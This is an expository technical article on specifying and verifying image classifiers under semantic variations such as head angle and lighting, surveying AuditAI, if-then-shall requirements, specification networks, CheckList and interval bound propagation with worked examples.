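# Testing deep learning models against specifications of viewpoint, lighting and other meaningful input changes

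## Background on image models, generators and verification

An image model is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns an answer, such as which object it shows, whether a chest X-ray has signs of pneumonia, or how far to turn a steering wheel. Pictures of the same thing can differ in ways that people have names for, like a turn of the head, fading light or rain. Such a change is called a *semantic variation*, and a *specification* states how the model must behave when the variation stays within a given range. Researchers check specifications using methods that range from mathematical proof to asking volunteers what they see in a picture.

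*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph wears eyeglasses. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer for a face turned less than 30 degrees from the camera as it does for that face seen from the front. So if it detects a woman's glasses when she faces the camera, it must still detect them when she turns her head by 10 or 29 degrees.

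### What a classifier computes, and what its accuracy measures

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The network puts these through many layers of arithmetic and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough. In the eyeglasses example, a score of zero or below means glasses, and a score above zero means none. Head angle is not a variable in this computation. Turning the head five degrees looks like a small change to a person, but it can change many pixel values at once.

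The usual way to judge a classifier is to set aside some photographs at random before training and count how many the trained network gets right. This held-out accuracy estimates performance on further photographs from the same source. Because it is an average, it barely reflects performance on the kinds of photographs that are rare in that source.

Turned heads are rare in the face datasets FFHQ and CelebA. FFHQ is a collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, often used to train face generators. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) ran a head-pose estimator over it and found about 60% of the faces frontal, 36% in a class around 22.5 degrees and only 4% at 45 degrees or more. The estimator is off by about 8 degrees on average, so these shares are rough. *GRAM* (2021), which presents a face generator, describes the head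 angles in FFHQ with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. If that curve is centred on the frontal view, about 6.5% of the portraits show a head turned by between 25 and 30 degrees. An eyeglasses classifier could fail on all of those and still score above 93% on held-out portraits. If its only fault were to miss glasses at those angles, its score would drop even less, since most of the people in those portraits may not be wearing any. *Pose-variant 3D Facial Attribute Generation* (2019) describes the head angles in CelebA, a set of about 203,000 face images with 40 labelled attributes, as heavily weighted towards near-frontal views.

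*Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) controlled the angles of the faces used in training. When those angles clustered tightly around the frontal view, with a standard deviation of 7 degrees, recognition dropped sharply at the underrepresented angles. Larger, newer models still have trouble with uncommon views. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) found that performance dropped sharply at unusual or ambiguous viewpoints in general-purpose vision models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with text. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), a variant of CLIP classified only 12% of objects correctly from the worst viewpoints. Converting each picture to a more typical view first raised that to 62%.

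A second problem, which collecting more photographs of the same kind does not solve, is that models with the same held-out accuracy can behave differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same networks on the same data several times, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed that sets the starting values. The copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy, but their results differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Two eyeglasses classifiers could therefore share their code, training data and held-out score and still disagree about a head at 28 degrees, and we could not tell from the score which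 one to trust. D'Amour and colleagues describe one remedy, contrastive evaluation, which changes one thing about an input and compares the model's outputs before and after, as the eyeglasses specification requires.

### Generators, encoders and latent codes

The comparison requires images of the same face at many angles with everything else unchanged. Ordinary photo collections rarely contain such a series, so many researchers generate one with a neural network.

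A *generator* is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture. The space of all such codes is the *latent space*. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, studied generators that produce a face image 1,024 pixels square from a code of 512 numbers. A random code produces a portrait of a person who does not exist, and changing the code slightly changes the face slightly. These generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that is itself trained to tell generated pictures from real ones.

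Shen and colleagues had to search for head angle because none of the 512 numbers in the latent code is labelled as controlling it. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and used a separate network to score each face's attributes. For head pose, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, roughly those turned furthest to the right and to the left, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction *n* at right angles to this boundary is the pose direction. To turn a head with latent code *z*, they computed *z* + α*n*, where α is a number the experimenter chooses.

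As α rises slowly from zero, a generated woman in glasses who starts out facing the camera turns her head. Her nose moves towards one edge of the picture, one ear disappears from view, the far lens narrows, and the frame of the glasses begins to slant. In the examples that Shen and colleagues show, the head turned smoothly, even though the boundary came only from sorting faces into left and right. The number α is not in degrees, so somebody still has to measure which value corresponds to a 30-degree turn. Pushing a code too far from the boundary also turns the face into a different person's. The researchers saw this happen beyond a distance of about five units, a region that random codes almost never reach.

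Faces generated from random codes also reproduce the uneven mix of head angles in the training photographs. Huber and colleagues found that 4.4% and 2.3% of heads were at angles of 45 degrees or more in two sets of faces from a generator trained on FFHQ, compared with 4.1% in FFHQ itself. Changing the code deliberately can produce rarer angles, and Shen and colleagues obtained profile views that their training data hardly contained. But the generator had few real photographs to learn from at such angles, so a tester has less reason to trust those images.

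An *encoder* does the reverse of a generator, turning a picture into a latent code. A tester can therefore encode a real photograph, shift the code along the pose direction, and have the generator draw the turned head. However, the generator may not reproduce the original face from its code. With the older of the two generators that Shen and colleagues tried, the recovered codes gave poor likenesses, and East Asian faces tended to come back looking Western. The newer one, StyleGAN, gave much better results. A poor likeness matters because the classifier is then tested on a face that looks like a different person's. The encoder in *CONFIG* (2020), a face generator trained partly on computer-rendered heads, had a related fault. When the head angle in a photograph lay outside the range of the rendered heads, the encoder stored the rotation in parts of the code meant for other features.

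### Disentanglement

If moving along the pose direction also removed the glasses, the eyeglasses test would be worthless, because the classifier should then change its answer. Researchers call a latent space *disentangled* when each number in the code, or each chosen direction, changes only one factor in the picture. This definition is informal, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no single formal definition is widely accepted.

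Real generators separate some pairs of factors well and others poorly. Shen and colleagues measured the cosine between the directions they had found, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Pose and eyeglasses scored −0.04. Eyeglasses and age scored 0.38, and eyeglasses and gender 0.52, because older men in the training photographs wore glasses more often than other people. A tester who moved a face without glasses towards "older" would therefore see glasses appear in some of the results. *GANalyzer* (2023) describes this mixing of age and glasses as typical of GANs. In *CONFIG*, changing the part of the code for skin texture also changed the style of the glasses, because the rendered training heads wore none and the network had to encode glasses in some existing part of the code.

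Shen and colleagues' partial fix was to subtract from the age direction its component along the eyeglasses direction. This worked on the older generator but failed in one of StyleGAN's two latent spaces. There, moving along the age direction added glasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract.

That failure shows that a cosine near zero does not rule out entanglement, so the −0.04 for pose should be treated with caution. The pose score also runs from left to right, so if glasses faded equally as the head turned either way, the two effects would cancel and the cosine would still be near zero. Checking for this requires looking at the turned faces.

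Locatello and colleagues proved that training cannot, in general, produce a disentangled latent space without labels for factors such as angle or age. Suppose a generator has a perfectly disentangled code whose numbers are statistically independent. A reversible function can scramble this code so that every new number affects every old factor, without changing the overall distribution of codes. The scrambled generator produces the same images with the same frequencies, so no method that learns from the images alone can tell the two generators apart. Telling them apart requires further assumptions about both the data and the model. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was no apparent way to identify the good models without labels.

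Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that one can recover the factors without labels, even when they are correlated, if every combination of factor values can occur, each factor changes the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes that the others cause, and some technical conditions hold. This theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge, because the right-angle condition is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Photographs of faces may not meet this condition. Turning a head moves the frame of the glasses across pixels that adding or removing the glasses would also change, and there is no obvious reason for those two changes to be perpendicular.

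### Tests, certificates and statistical certificates

If the pictures are good enough, we can *test* whether the classifier meets the specification by running it on finitely many inputs. For example, we could draw a face at every whole degree from −30 to 30 and check the 61 answers. A single wrong answer, called a *counterexample*, shows that the classifier doesn't meet the specification. But even if all 61 are right, the classifier could still be wrong at 12.4 degrees. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which a function returns its input unchanged, and the output must be at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. Inputs of 1, 1.05 and 1.1 all pass, but 0.99 fails.

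A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that the specification holds for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof. Many verifiers use bound propagation, which computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce for inputs in the set. If even the worst output within those bounds meets the specification, the specification is proved for the whole set.

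A *statistical certificate* falls between the two. It is a guarantee computed from random samples that holds with a stated confidence. If 299 randomly drawn inputs all pass, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a classifier that failed more often would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time. The claim applies only to the distribution from which the inputs were drawn. Head angles of 25 to 30 degrees in either direction make up a sixth of the sample if angles are drawn evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, but only a small share if they are drawn from the FFHQ spread, so the same classifier may fail the first check and pass the second. Neither check rules out a failure at a particular angle. Verification papers call such methods "probably sound" or, as in *Sciduction* (2012), "probabilistically sound".

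A verifier is *sound* if every specification it approves is true. A sound verifier may still fail to approve some true specifications.

A verifier is *complete* if it approves every true specification. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a true specification.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) observes that a search for counterexamples is complete if it approves whenever it finds none, but such a search can approve false specifications. Verification researchers mostly insist on soundness and give up completeness when they must. Every method in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is sound, but only some are complete. The drawback is that an incomplete verifier can overestimate the range of possible outputs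 and, as *FAME* (2026) explains, answer "don't know" about a true property.

A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong results about a running system. Proofs usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In one common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour switched on only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tried. They designed the networks to deceive, so the result is more relevant to a dishonest supplier than to an ordinary eyeglasses classifier. Programming errors in the verifier are a more common risk, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that they are hard to catch when nobody can find a counterexample.

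Different kinds of evidence about semantic variations cover different sets of inputs. Proofs for pixel changes cover all images within a fixed distance of one photograph, and related proofs cover the images that a formula for rotation or brightness produces. Proofs that use a generator cover the images it can produce along a direction in its latent space, even if a camera would never record them. Test suites of generated images cover a finite list of images, as do experiments with rendered scenes and controlled photographs, but in those experiments the experimenter sets the angle or lighting and knows its true value. Human judgements help define these sets by assessing whether a test image looks real and keeps its label, and how far a variation can reasonably go. The set is harder to define for camera-based controllers in cars and aircraft, because each steering command changes the next image.

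## How a specification is written in terms people understand

Every specification has a *precondition*, which states the inputs it covers, and a *postcondition*, which states what the model's output must satisfy on them. Both are easy to write for small changes to pixels. The precondition can cover every image whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by no more than a small number ε (a *pixel ball*), and the postcondition can require the classifier to give all of these images the same answer. A computer can tell whether an image belongs to the ball by comparing two lists of numbers. No comparison that simple can identify images of "the same woman with her head turned by 20 degrees", so researchers have looked for other ways to write the precondition.

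### Why "in the same lane" has no pixel formula

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tests image models against written requirements. One requirement is that a network driving a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. The postcondition, that the car must not accelerate, is simple to check because the network outputs a number for acceleration, which must be zero or less.

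The precondition is much harder to write. The camera produces colour pictures 900 pixels wide and 256 high, or 691,200 numbers each. A pixel version of "in the same lane" would have to sort every possible list of 691,200 numbers into those that show a vehicle in the same lane and those that don't. The vehicle could be a white van or a red sports car. The lane lines could be solid, dashed or double, and the paint fresh or worn. On a bend, a car in the same lane appears off to one side of the picture. Lighting and the reflectivity of the road surface change the colours of everything. All of these differences change many pixels without affecting whether the two vehicles share a lane.

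Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) also argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formula describing every position, shape and orientation of a stop sign in terms of pixels would itself be a stop-sign detector, so nobody would need to train a network.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed stating requirements in a *semantic feature space* instead of in pixels. A point *s* in this space describes a scene by properties such as which cars and pedestrians are present and how the road runs. A process they call rendering turns the description into a picture, R(*s*) = *x*. Their robustness condition requires that if *s* and *s′* are similar, the network's outputs on R(*s*) and R(*s′*) are similar too. This includes cases where the pixels of the two pictures differ too much for a pixel ball around one to contain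 the other. In slides for a later talk, Seshia asks about "big" changes in pixels that produce an equivalent input, such as a turned head.

A specification can link a term such as "viewing angle" to images in two ways. It can use a renderer or generator, which produces an image from a given angle, but then it covers only the images that the renderer or generator can produce. It can instead use an extractor, which measures the angle in an existing image, and then it covers every image whose measured angle is in the specified range.

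### The AuditAI formula

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use an extractor in AuditAI, their method for auditing image models. Each of their unit tests has the form

F(*x*, *y*) ≤ 0 for all *x* with eᵢ(*x*) in Sᵢ, where *y* = f(*x*).

Here *x* is a picture, f is the classifier and *y* is its output. The encoder eᵢ extracts one factor from the picture, and Sᵢ is the range of that factor the test covers. The index *i* numbers the tests, so head angle and lighting each have a separate test. F converts the requirement into a number that is zero or negative when the output is acceptable.

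In the eyeglasses example, e(*x*) is the angle of the face and S contains all angles smaller than 30 degrees in either direction. With scores of zero or below again meaning glasses, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set

F(*x*, *y*) = −f(*x*) · f(*x*₀),

where *x*₀ is the same face without any rotation. Suppose a woman in glasses scores −2.0 from the front and −0.5 at 20 degrees. The product of the two scores is 1.0, so F is −1.0 and the classifier passes at that angle. If her score at 28 degrees is +0.3, the product is −0.6, F is +0.6 and the classifier fails. A man without glasses who scores +1.5 from the front and +0.8 when turned gives F = −1.2, which passes. The formula is slightly too lenient at exactly zero. A score of 0 counts as glasses, but F is then 0 whatever the frontal score was, so the classifier passes even if its answer has changed.

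A bigger limitation is that this F compares the classifier's answers with each other, not with the true label. If the classifier misses the woman's glasses from the front, it passes only if it keeps missing them as she turns. The formula also needs *x*₀, a frontal photograph identical in every other way to the one of the turned head, and photographs don't come with such a match. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore start by assuming a generator that can draw the same face at any angle. When they later train and verify real classifiers, they instead require the classifier to give the true label throughout the range.

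### Designer, auditor and user

AuditAI divides the work among three parties. A designer trains the model. An auditor lists the specifications, checks the trained model against them, and sends it back for more work if it fails. The end user receives the model that passes and a *spec sheet* that lists the verified range for each unit test. Before relying on the model for a new photograph, the user runs the photograph through the encoder and checks that the factor is in the listed range. A similar notion in self-driving car engineering is the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is built to handle.

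The auditor can choose a range of input changes and measure how well the model performs within it, or set a required level of performance and find the range over which the model meets it. For example, one of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' unit tests checks whether a face classifier stays above 95% accuracy within a given angle, and another finds the lighting conditions under which it stays above 86%.

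The spec sheet is less exact than the proofs behind it. Each proof applies to one face and covers latent codes within ε of that face's code. To get a single range, Bharadhwaj and colleagues average the lower ends of all these ranges and subtract one standard deviation, then average the upper ends and add one standard deviation. The result is a range of latent codes, not degrees. If the pose codes of the training faces had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ε were 0.5, the sheet would list −1.5 to 1.5. A new face with a pose code of 1.4 would be in range, but no proof would cover it, because the proofs were about other faces. The sheet is therefore a rough guide to where the auditor has examined the classifier, and a user who wanted a certificate for a particular photograph would have to run the verifier on it.

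The parties are also less separate than this description suggests. In the version of the audit that Bharadhwaj and colleagues carry out, the classifier and the generative model share one encoder, which they train with the specification in mind. The auditor therefore measures head angle with part of the system under audit, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that a thorough audit needs a clear separation between development and testing.

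### If-then-shall requirements

Engineers of aircraft and medical devices usually write requirements in sentences, and many use fixed templates to keep the sentences unambiguous. Mozumder and colleagues adopt one such template:

If *precondition*, then the LC shall *postcondition*.

LC stands for "learned component", the trained network inside a larger system. Writers fill the template with terms from an agreed glossary, each of which is either true or false of a picture, and join them with "and", "or" and "not". Some terms are shorthand. For example, "black hair" also means not brown hair, not blond hair and not bald, and "within 10 meters" covers the glossary's three distance bands up to 10 meters. A separate glossary defines the outputs. For instance, "accelerate" means an acceleration above zero.

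The rule about the vehicle ahead comes from section 46.2-816 of the Virginia Code, which forbids following another vehicle too closely. The state's driver's manual explains "closely" as a gap of two, three or four seconds. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made their requirement weaker than the law. Its precondition covers only vehicles within 10 metres, which they describe as closer than any of these gaps, and its postcondition forbids acceleration but doesn't require braking. A network that breaks the requirement should therefore always break the law too.

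This reasoning fails at low speed. Below 18 kilometres per hour, a car covers less than 10 metres in two seconds, so it can keep a two-second gap and still be within 10 metres of the car in front. A driver who speeds up slightly in a slow queue could break the requirement without following too closely. The precondition does not mention speed, and a single picture does not show how fast the car is moving.

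*NeuroStrata* (2025) translates a description of a traffic scene in ordinary language into temporal logic. This logic can express rules about events over time because it adds operators such as "eventually" to the usual "and" and "not". The formula applies to a series of *scene graphs*, which are diagrams of the objects in a video and the relations between them. So far, *NeuroStrata* has used such formulas mainly to train a network that extracts scene graphs, by penalising it when its output does not fit the description.

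Mozumder and colleagues used a zoology textbook to write rules for object recognition. Under one rule, if a picture shows a "single real animal" with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, the network must label it as some kind of bird. The words "single real animal" exclude paintings and mixed flocks. The network chooses among the 1,000 labels of the image collection ImageNet, of which 59 are kinds of bird. Any of the 59 satisfies the rule, so a network that labels a hen as a pelican still passes.

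A glossary term still needs a method for determining whether it applies to an image. For driving scenes, Mozumder and colleagues used software that builds a scene graph from each image. If the graph records that the camera car is in lane 1, that lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and that car 17 is in lane 2, the software follows these links and labels car 17 "in the lane to the left". For faces, they used a model that answers questions about images to check whether each term applied, as well as labels that people had assigned. In practice, the meaning of "in the same lane" therefore depends on which cars the scene-graph software places in the same lane.

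### A second network as part of the specification

Xie and colleagues bring the connection between words and pictures into the specification itself. They train a second network *g*, called a specification network, to recognise stop signs, and require of the driving network f that

if g(*x*) = "yes", then f(*x*) = "decelerate".

To check this, Xie and colleagues translate both networks into one logical formula and have a solver search for a picture on which *g* outputs "yes" and *f* outputs anything other than "decelerate". If the solver shows that no such picture exists, the rule is proved for every input. The same notation can express a pixel ball, or a requirement that applies only to pictures that resemble the training data. In the second case, *g* is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, and the rule applies only where the reconstruction is close to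 the original. In tests on handwritten digits, the counterexamples found without this restriction were often random noise, while the two they show from the restricted search are much closer to real digits.

These experiments used very small networks. For the traffic-sign rules, Xie and colleagues shrank the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels and used a classifier with 36 hidden neurons. The solver proved that whenever the specification network *g* recognised a particular sign, the classifier gave the matching label. For digits, the same kind of rule failed in every case that the solver finished. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference. Another possible explanation, which should be ruled out, is that *g* hardly ever outputs "yes" for the signs, because the rule doesn't constrain the classifier on pictures where *g* outputs "no".

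Training a separate network for every term is laborious, so more recent proposals use vision-language models, which have already learned to connect many words to images from huge numbers of pictures with text. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) presents a specification language, Con_spec, whose basic statement is that one concept is stronger than another for a given class. For example, a specification could require "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" whenever a classifier answers "truck". The model CLIP measures the strength of each concept by how closely the picture matches the word. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes a planned tool, SemaLens, which builds on the work of Mozumder and colleagues. It would generate test pictures from requirements in ordinary language, monitor video for named concepts, and help locate the part of a network that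 caused an error.

### CheckList and the three kinds of test for text

Tests for language models are easier to write because a person can edit a sentence directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three types of test.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and fills the slots from word lists, which gives hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food." An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a message to an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You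 are lame." to a complaint should not make the model rate it as more positive, and the test counts a failure if the rating rises by more than 0.1.

In November 2019, Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 76.4% of the negation examples, 20.8% of the location changes and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. The language model RoBERTa scored 94.8% on held-out examples of the same task but failed 30.2% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Later models have replaced these systems. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who worked without it. Nobody ran such a comparison for the image methods above, where the researchers wrote the requirements themselves.

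The table below puts the eyeglasses requirement into each form. Only the AuditAI version comes from its own paper, and the others are translations.

| Form | The eyeglasses requirement | What decides whether a picture is covered |
|---|---|---|
| AuditAI formula (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | −f(*x*) · f(*x*₀) ≤ 0 for all *x* with a measured head angle below 30° | An encoder that measures the angle |
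| If-then-shall (Mozumder and colleagues) | If the person is wearing eyeglasses and the head is turned by less than 30 degrees, then the LC shall label as eyeglasses | Labels from people or software for each glossary term |
| Specification network (Xie and colleagues) | If g(*x*) = "glasses, under 30 degrees", then f(*x*) = "glasses" | A separately trained network *g* |
| CheckList invariance test (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Turn the head by up to 30 degrees, and the answer must stay the same | The tester who makes the change |

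### Invariance and input-output relations

Two of the four versions in the table, the AuditAI formula and the CheckList test, require the answer to stay the same. Seshia and colleagues call this *semantic invariance* and give the example of a car detector whose answer should not depend on where the car is in the picture or how large it appears. The other two versions require a particular answer, which makes them *input-output relations*. A relation has the form P(*x*) ⇒ Q(*x*, *y*), meaning that whenever the input *x* satisfies condition P, the output *y* must satisfy condition Q. A tester can find a violation of a relation from one input and its output, but usually has to compare the outputs for two inputs to find a violation of invariance.

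A classifier that answers "no glasses" to every picture is invariant to head angle, but it breaks the if-then-shall requirement every time somebody wears glasses. A network can also satisfy a requirement without being invariant. If it labels a hen "hen" from the left and "pelican" from the right, both answers satisfy the bird rule, but the answer has changed. When a requirement accepts only one answer, a classifier that satisfies it must also be invariant for the people it covers, because it answers "glasses" at every angle for everybody who wears them. The requirement places no limits on the answers for people without glasses, so a tester would need to write another one for them.

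Researchers' names for requirements do not always follow this distinction. Mozumder and colleagues wrote six requirements about people with eyeglasses and a second feature, such as black hair, a moustache or a hat. They classified these as robustness requirements because the answer should stay the same when the second feature changes. However, all six have the form of relations, because each specifies the correct label.

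Most early work concerned invariance. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) described verification as "mainly limited" to it, and Mozumder and colleagues still found in 2025 that most testing and analysis of neural networks dealt with robustness. Ribeiro and colleagues point out, for text, that invariance tests can use unlabelled data because the tester does not need to know the right answer for any input. However, a useless model can pass, such as a classifier that always answers "no glasses". A directional test would expose this classifier, because its answer should change when the tester puts glasses on a bare face.

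### Every input, or 95% of inputs

The AuditAI formula applies to every *x* in the range, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues also describe unit tests in terms of "accuracy over 95%". A classifier can meet either criterion and fail the other.

Suppose a classifier is right about every face turned up to 29 degrees in either direction and wrong about every face turned between 29 and 30. If the test angles are spread evenly from −30 to 30 degrees, it is right on 58 of every 60 pictures, or 96.7%. It passes the 95% test, but it isn't right over the whole range for any person. The classifier that always answers "no glasses" satisfies the AuditAI formula for every face at every angle, but if half of the people wear glasses, its accuracy is 50% and it fails the 95% test. This is possible only because the formula compares the classifier with itself, not with the true label. If both requirements were about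 the true label, a classifier that was right on every input would also pass the 95% test.

The result also depends on whether we count pictures or people. If 100 people are each photographed at 61 angles and a classifier makes exactly one mistake per person, it is right on 98.4% of the pictures, but there is no person for whom it is right at all 61 angles. The *verified error* that Bharadhwaj and colleagues report is closer to the count by person. It is the share of test inputs for which the verifier could not prove the requirement over the whole range of variation. A verified error of 5% therefore means that the requirement holds over the whole range for 95% of the test faces, and may or may not hold for the other 5%. Requiring a verified error of at most 5% is one way to combine "for all" and "95%" in a single requirement, and it is considerably stricter than requiring 95% accuracy.

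The percentage also depends on how the tester samples the pictures, as it does for a statistical certificate. Seshia and colleagues suggest making this choice explicit by using a probabilistic programming language to write a short program that generates random scenes. Anyone who reads the program can then see how often it produces a head at 29 degrees.

### When the range changes the right answer

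Glasses remain visible when a head turns by 30 degrees. At 150 degrees the image mostly shows the back of the head, and a classifier that detects visible glasses should change its answer. If the tester's range included that angle, the AuditAI formula would count the correct answer as a failure. The angle at which glasses disappear from view also differs between people, because long hair can hide thin frames well before it hides thick ones. The tester can choose a range narrow enough that the glasses stay visible on everyone, and some researchers set the limit by measuring where human viewers begin to make mistakes. The tester can also add a condition such as "and the glasses are visible" to the precondition.

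Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network against the requirement that the car decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed often, and when the researchers looked at the failures, they saw red lights too far down the road for a driver to need to slow down yet. They suggest that a developer might add "within 25 meters" to the requirement. The failures were therefore at least partly due to a fault in the requirement, which nobody had noticed before the test.

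Whether an edit should change a model's answer can depend on where the edit is made. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. If two duplicate questions contain the same name, replacing it in both should leave the answer unchanged, but replacing it in only one should change the answer because the questions are no longer duplicates. The specification therefore has to state whether the name is replaced in one question or both.

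Exact limits cause problems even when the range is sensible. Mozumder and colleagues note that a person can hardly tell from a picture whether a vehicle is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away, and their image generator seemed similarly imprecise. If the limit is 10 metres, a tester cannot be sure whether the requirement applies to a picture generated near that distance. Testing "must not accelerate" only up to 8 metres, for example, avoids most of these unclear cases but leaves the last two metres untested.

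### When several factors vary together

Read literally, the AuditAI formula covers every picture with a head angle below 30 degrees, including dark pictures, blurred pictures, and pictures of people in hats. Bharadhwaj and colleagues test a much narrower set, because they vary one factor and hold the rest of the latent code fixed. A classifier can pass separate tests for head angle and lighting and still fail when both change together.

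Suppose a classifier detects glasses when its score is below zero, and a woman wearing glasses scores −10 from the front in good light. Turning her head to 29 degrees adds 7 to the score, and dimming the light adds 6. Either change alone leaves the score negative, at −3 or −4, but both together raise it to +3, and the classifier misses her glasses. A spec sheet that listed a verified range for each factor separately would not show this failure.

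The if-then-shall template can express such combinations directly, since "and the light is dim" is another glossary term. For their face and digit requirements, Mozumder and colleagues chose combinations that occur in less than about 1% of the pictures in the data. Five factors with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones to test. Some combinations are impossible, such as a handwritten digit that leans both left and far to the right, so their absence from the tests is not a gap in coverage.

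### When the extractor makes mistakes

All of the image methods depend on measuring the factor, and the measurement can be wrong. The head-pose estimator that Huber and colleagues ran over FFHQ was off by about 8 degrees on average. If a classifier is verified up to 30 degrees and the spec sheet lists that limit, a head turned by 37 degrees can measure as 29, and the user will rely on the classifier outside its verified range. A head at 23 degrees can also measure as 31, and the user will reject a photograph that the classifier could have handled. An auditor can allow for the first kind of error by verifying up to 38 degrees and listing 30, although some errors will be larger than the 8-degree average and exceed this margin.

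Human labels also contain errors. Mozumder and colleagues trained a classifier to check whether their generated pictures showed wavy hair as required, but its accuracy was only 70.8%. They then looked at ten photographs that people had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair but that their classifiers had rejected. In one, the person wore no glasses, and in four, the person did not have wavy hair.

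A specification network's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. If *g* detects a stop sign where there is none, the solver may return that picture as a counterexample, and a person who looks at it will see the mistake. If *g* misses a real sign, the rule does not apply to that picture, and the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake. The worst case is a faded sign that both networks miss, because the car fails to slow down and the rule still counts as satisfied. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training *g* on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. AuditAI's shared encoder lacks this separation. If it encodes the angle of an unusual face incorrectly, the classifier receives the same faulty code that the user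 relies on to decide whether the face is in range.

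## Proofs for pixel changes and for changes given by a formula

A list of number ranges defines a pixel ball completely, without an encoder, glossary or second network. Researchers therefore proved specifications about pixel balls first, using bound propagation, and most later proofs about semantic variation reuse this technique.

### Bound propagation, step by step

The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel value, and works out the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. Most layers either compute weighted sums or apply a simple function such as the *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both are easy to bound. If *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 3 and 5, then 2*a* − *b* is between −3 and 1, and ReLU(2*a* − *b*) is between 0 and 1. The verifier ends with limits for the *margin*, the score of the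 correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin's lower limit is above zero, the classifier classifies every picture in the set correctly.

This simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). A network with one input *z* and two hidden neurons is enough to show its weakness:

h₁ = ReLU(1 + *z*), h₂ = ReLU(1 − *z*), margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1, with *z* between −ε and ε.

When *z* is between −1 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, the two *z* terms cancel, and the margin is exactly 1. When |*z*| > 1, one neuron outputs zero and the other outputs 1 + |*z*|, so the margin is |*z*|. The margin is therefore never below 1, and the specification "the margin is positive" is true for every ε.

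Interval bounds prove this only for small ε. When ε is at most 1, each hidden neuron lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Adding the two lower limits gives 2 − 2ε, so the lower limit for the margin is 1 − 2ε, which is positive only if ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the limit is −0.2 and the verifier returns "unknown". The first neuron is lowest when *z* = −ε and the second when *z* = ε, so they cannot both be lowest at once, but the intervals do not include this constraint.

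CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each neuron with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes IBP as the special case in which all these lines are flat. For ε up to 1, the lines in the example, h₁ = 1 + *z* and h₂ = 1 − *z*, are exact. Adding them cancels *z*, so the verifier finds the true margin of 1.

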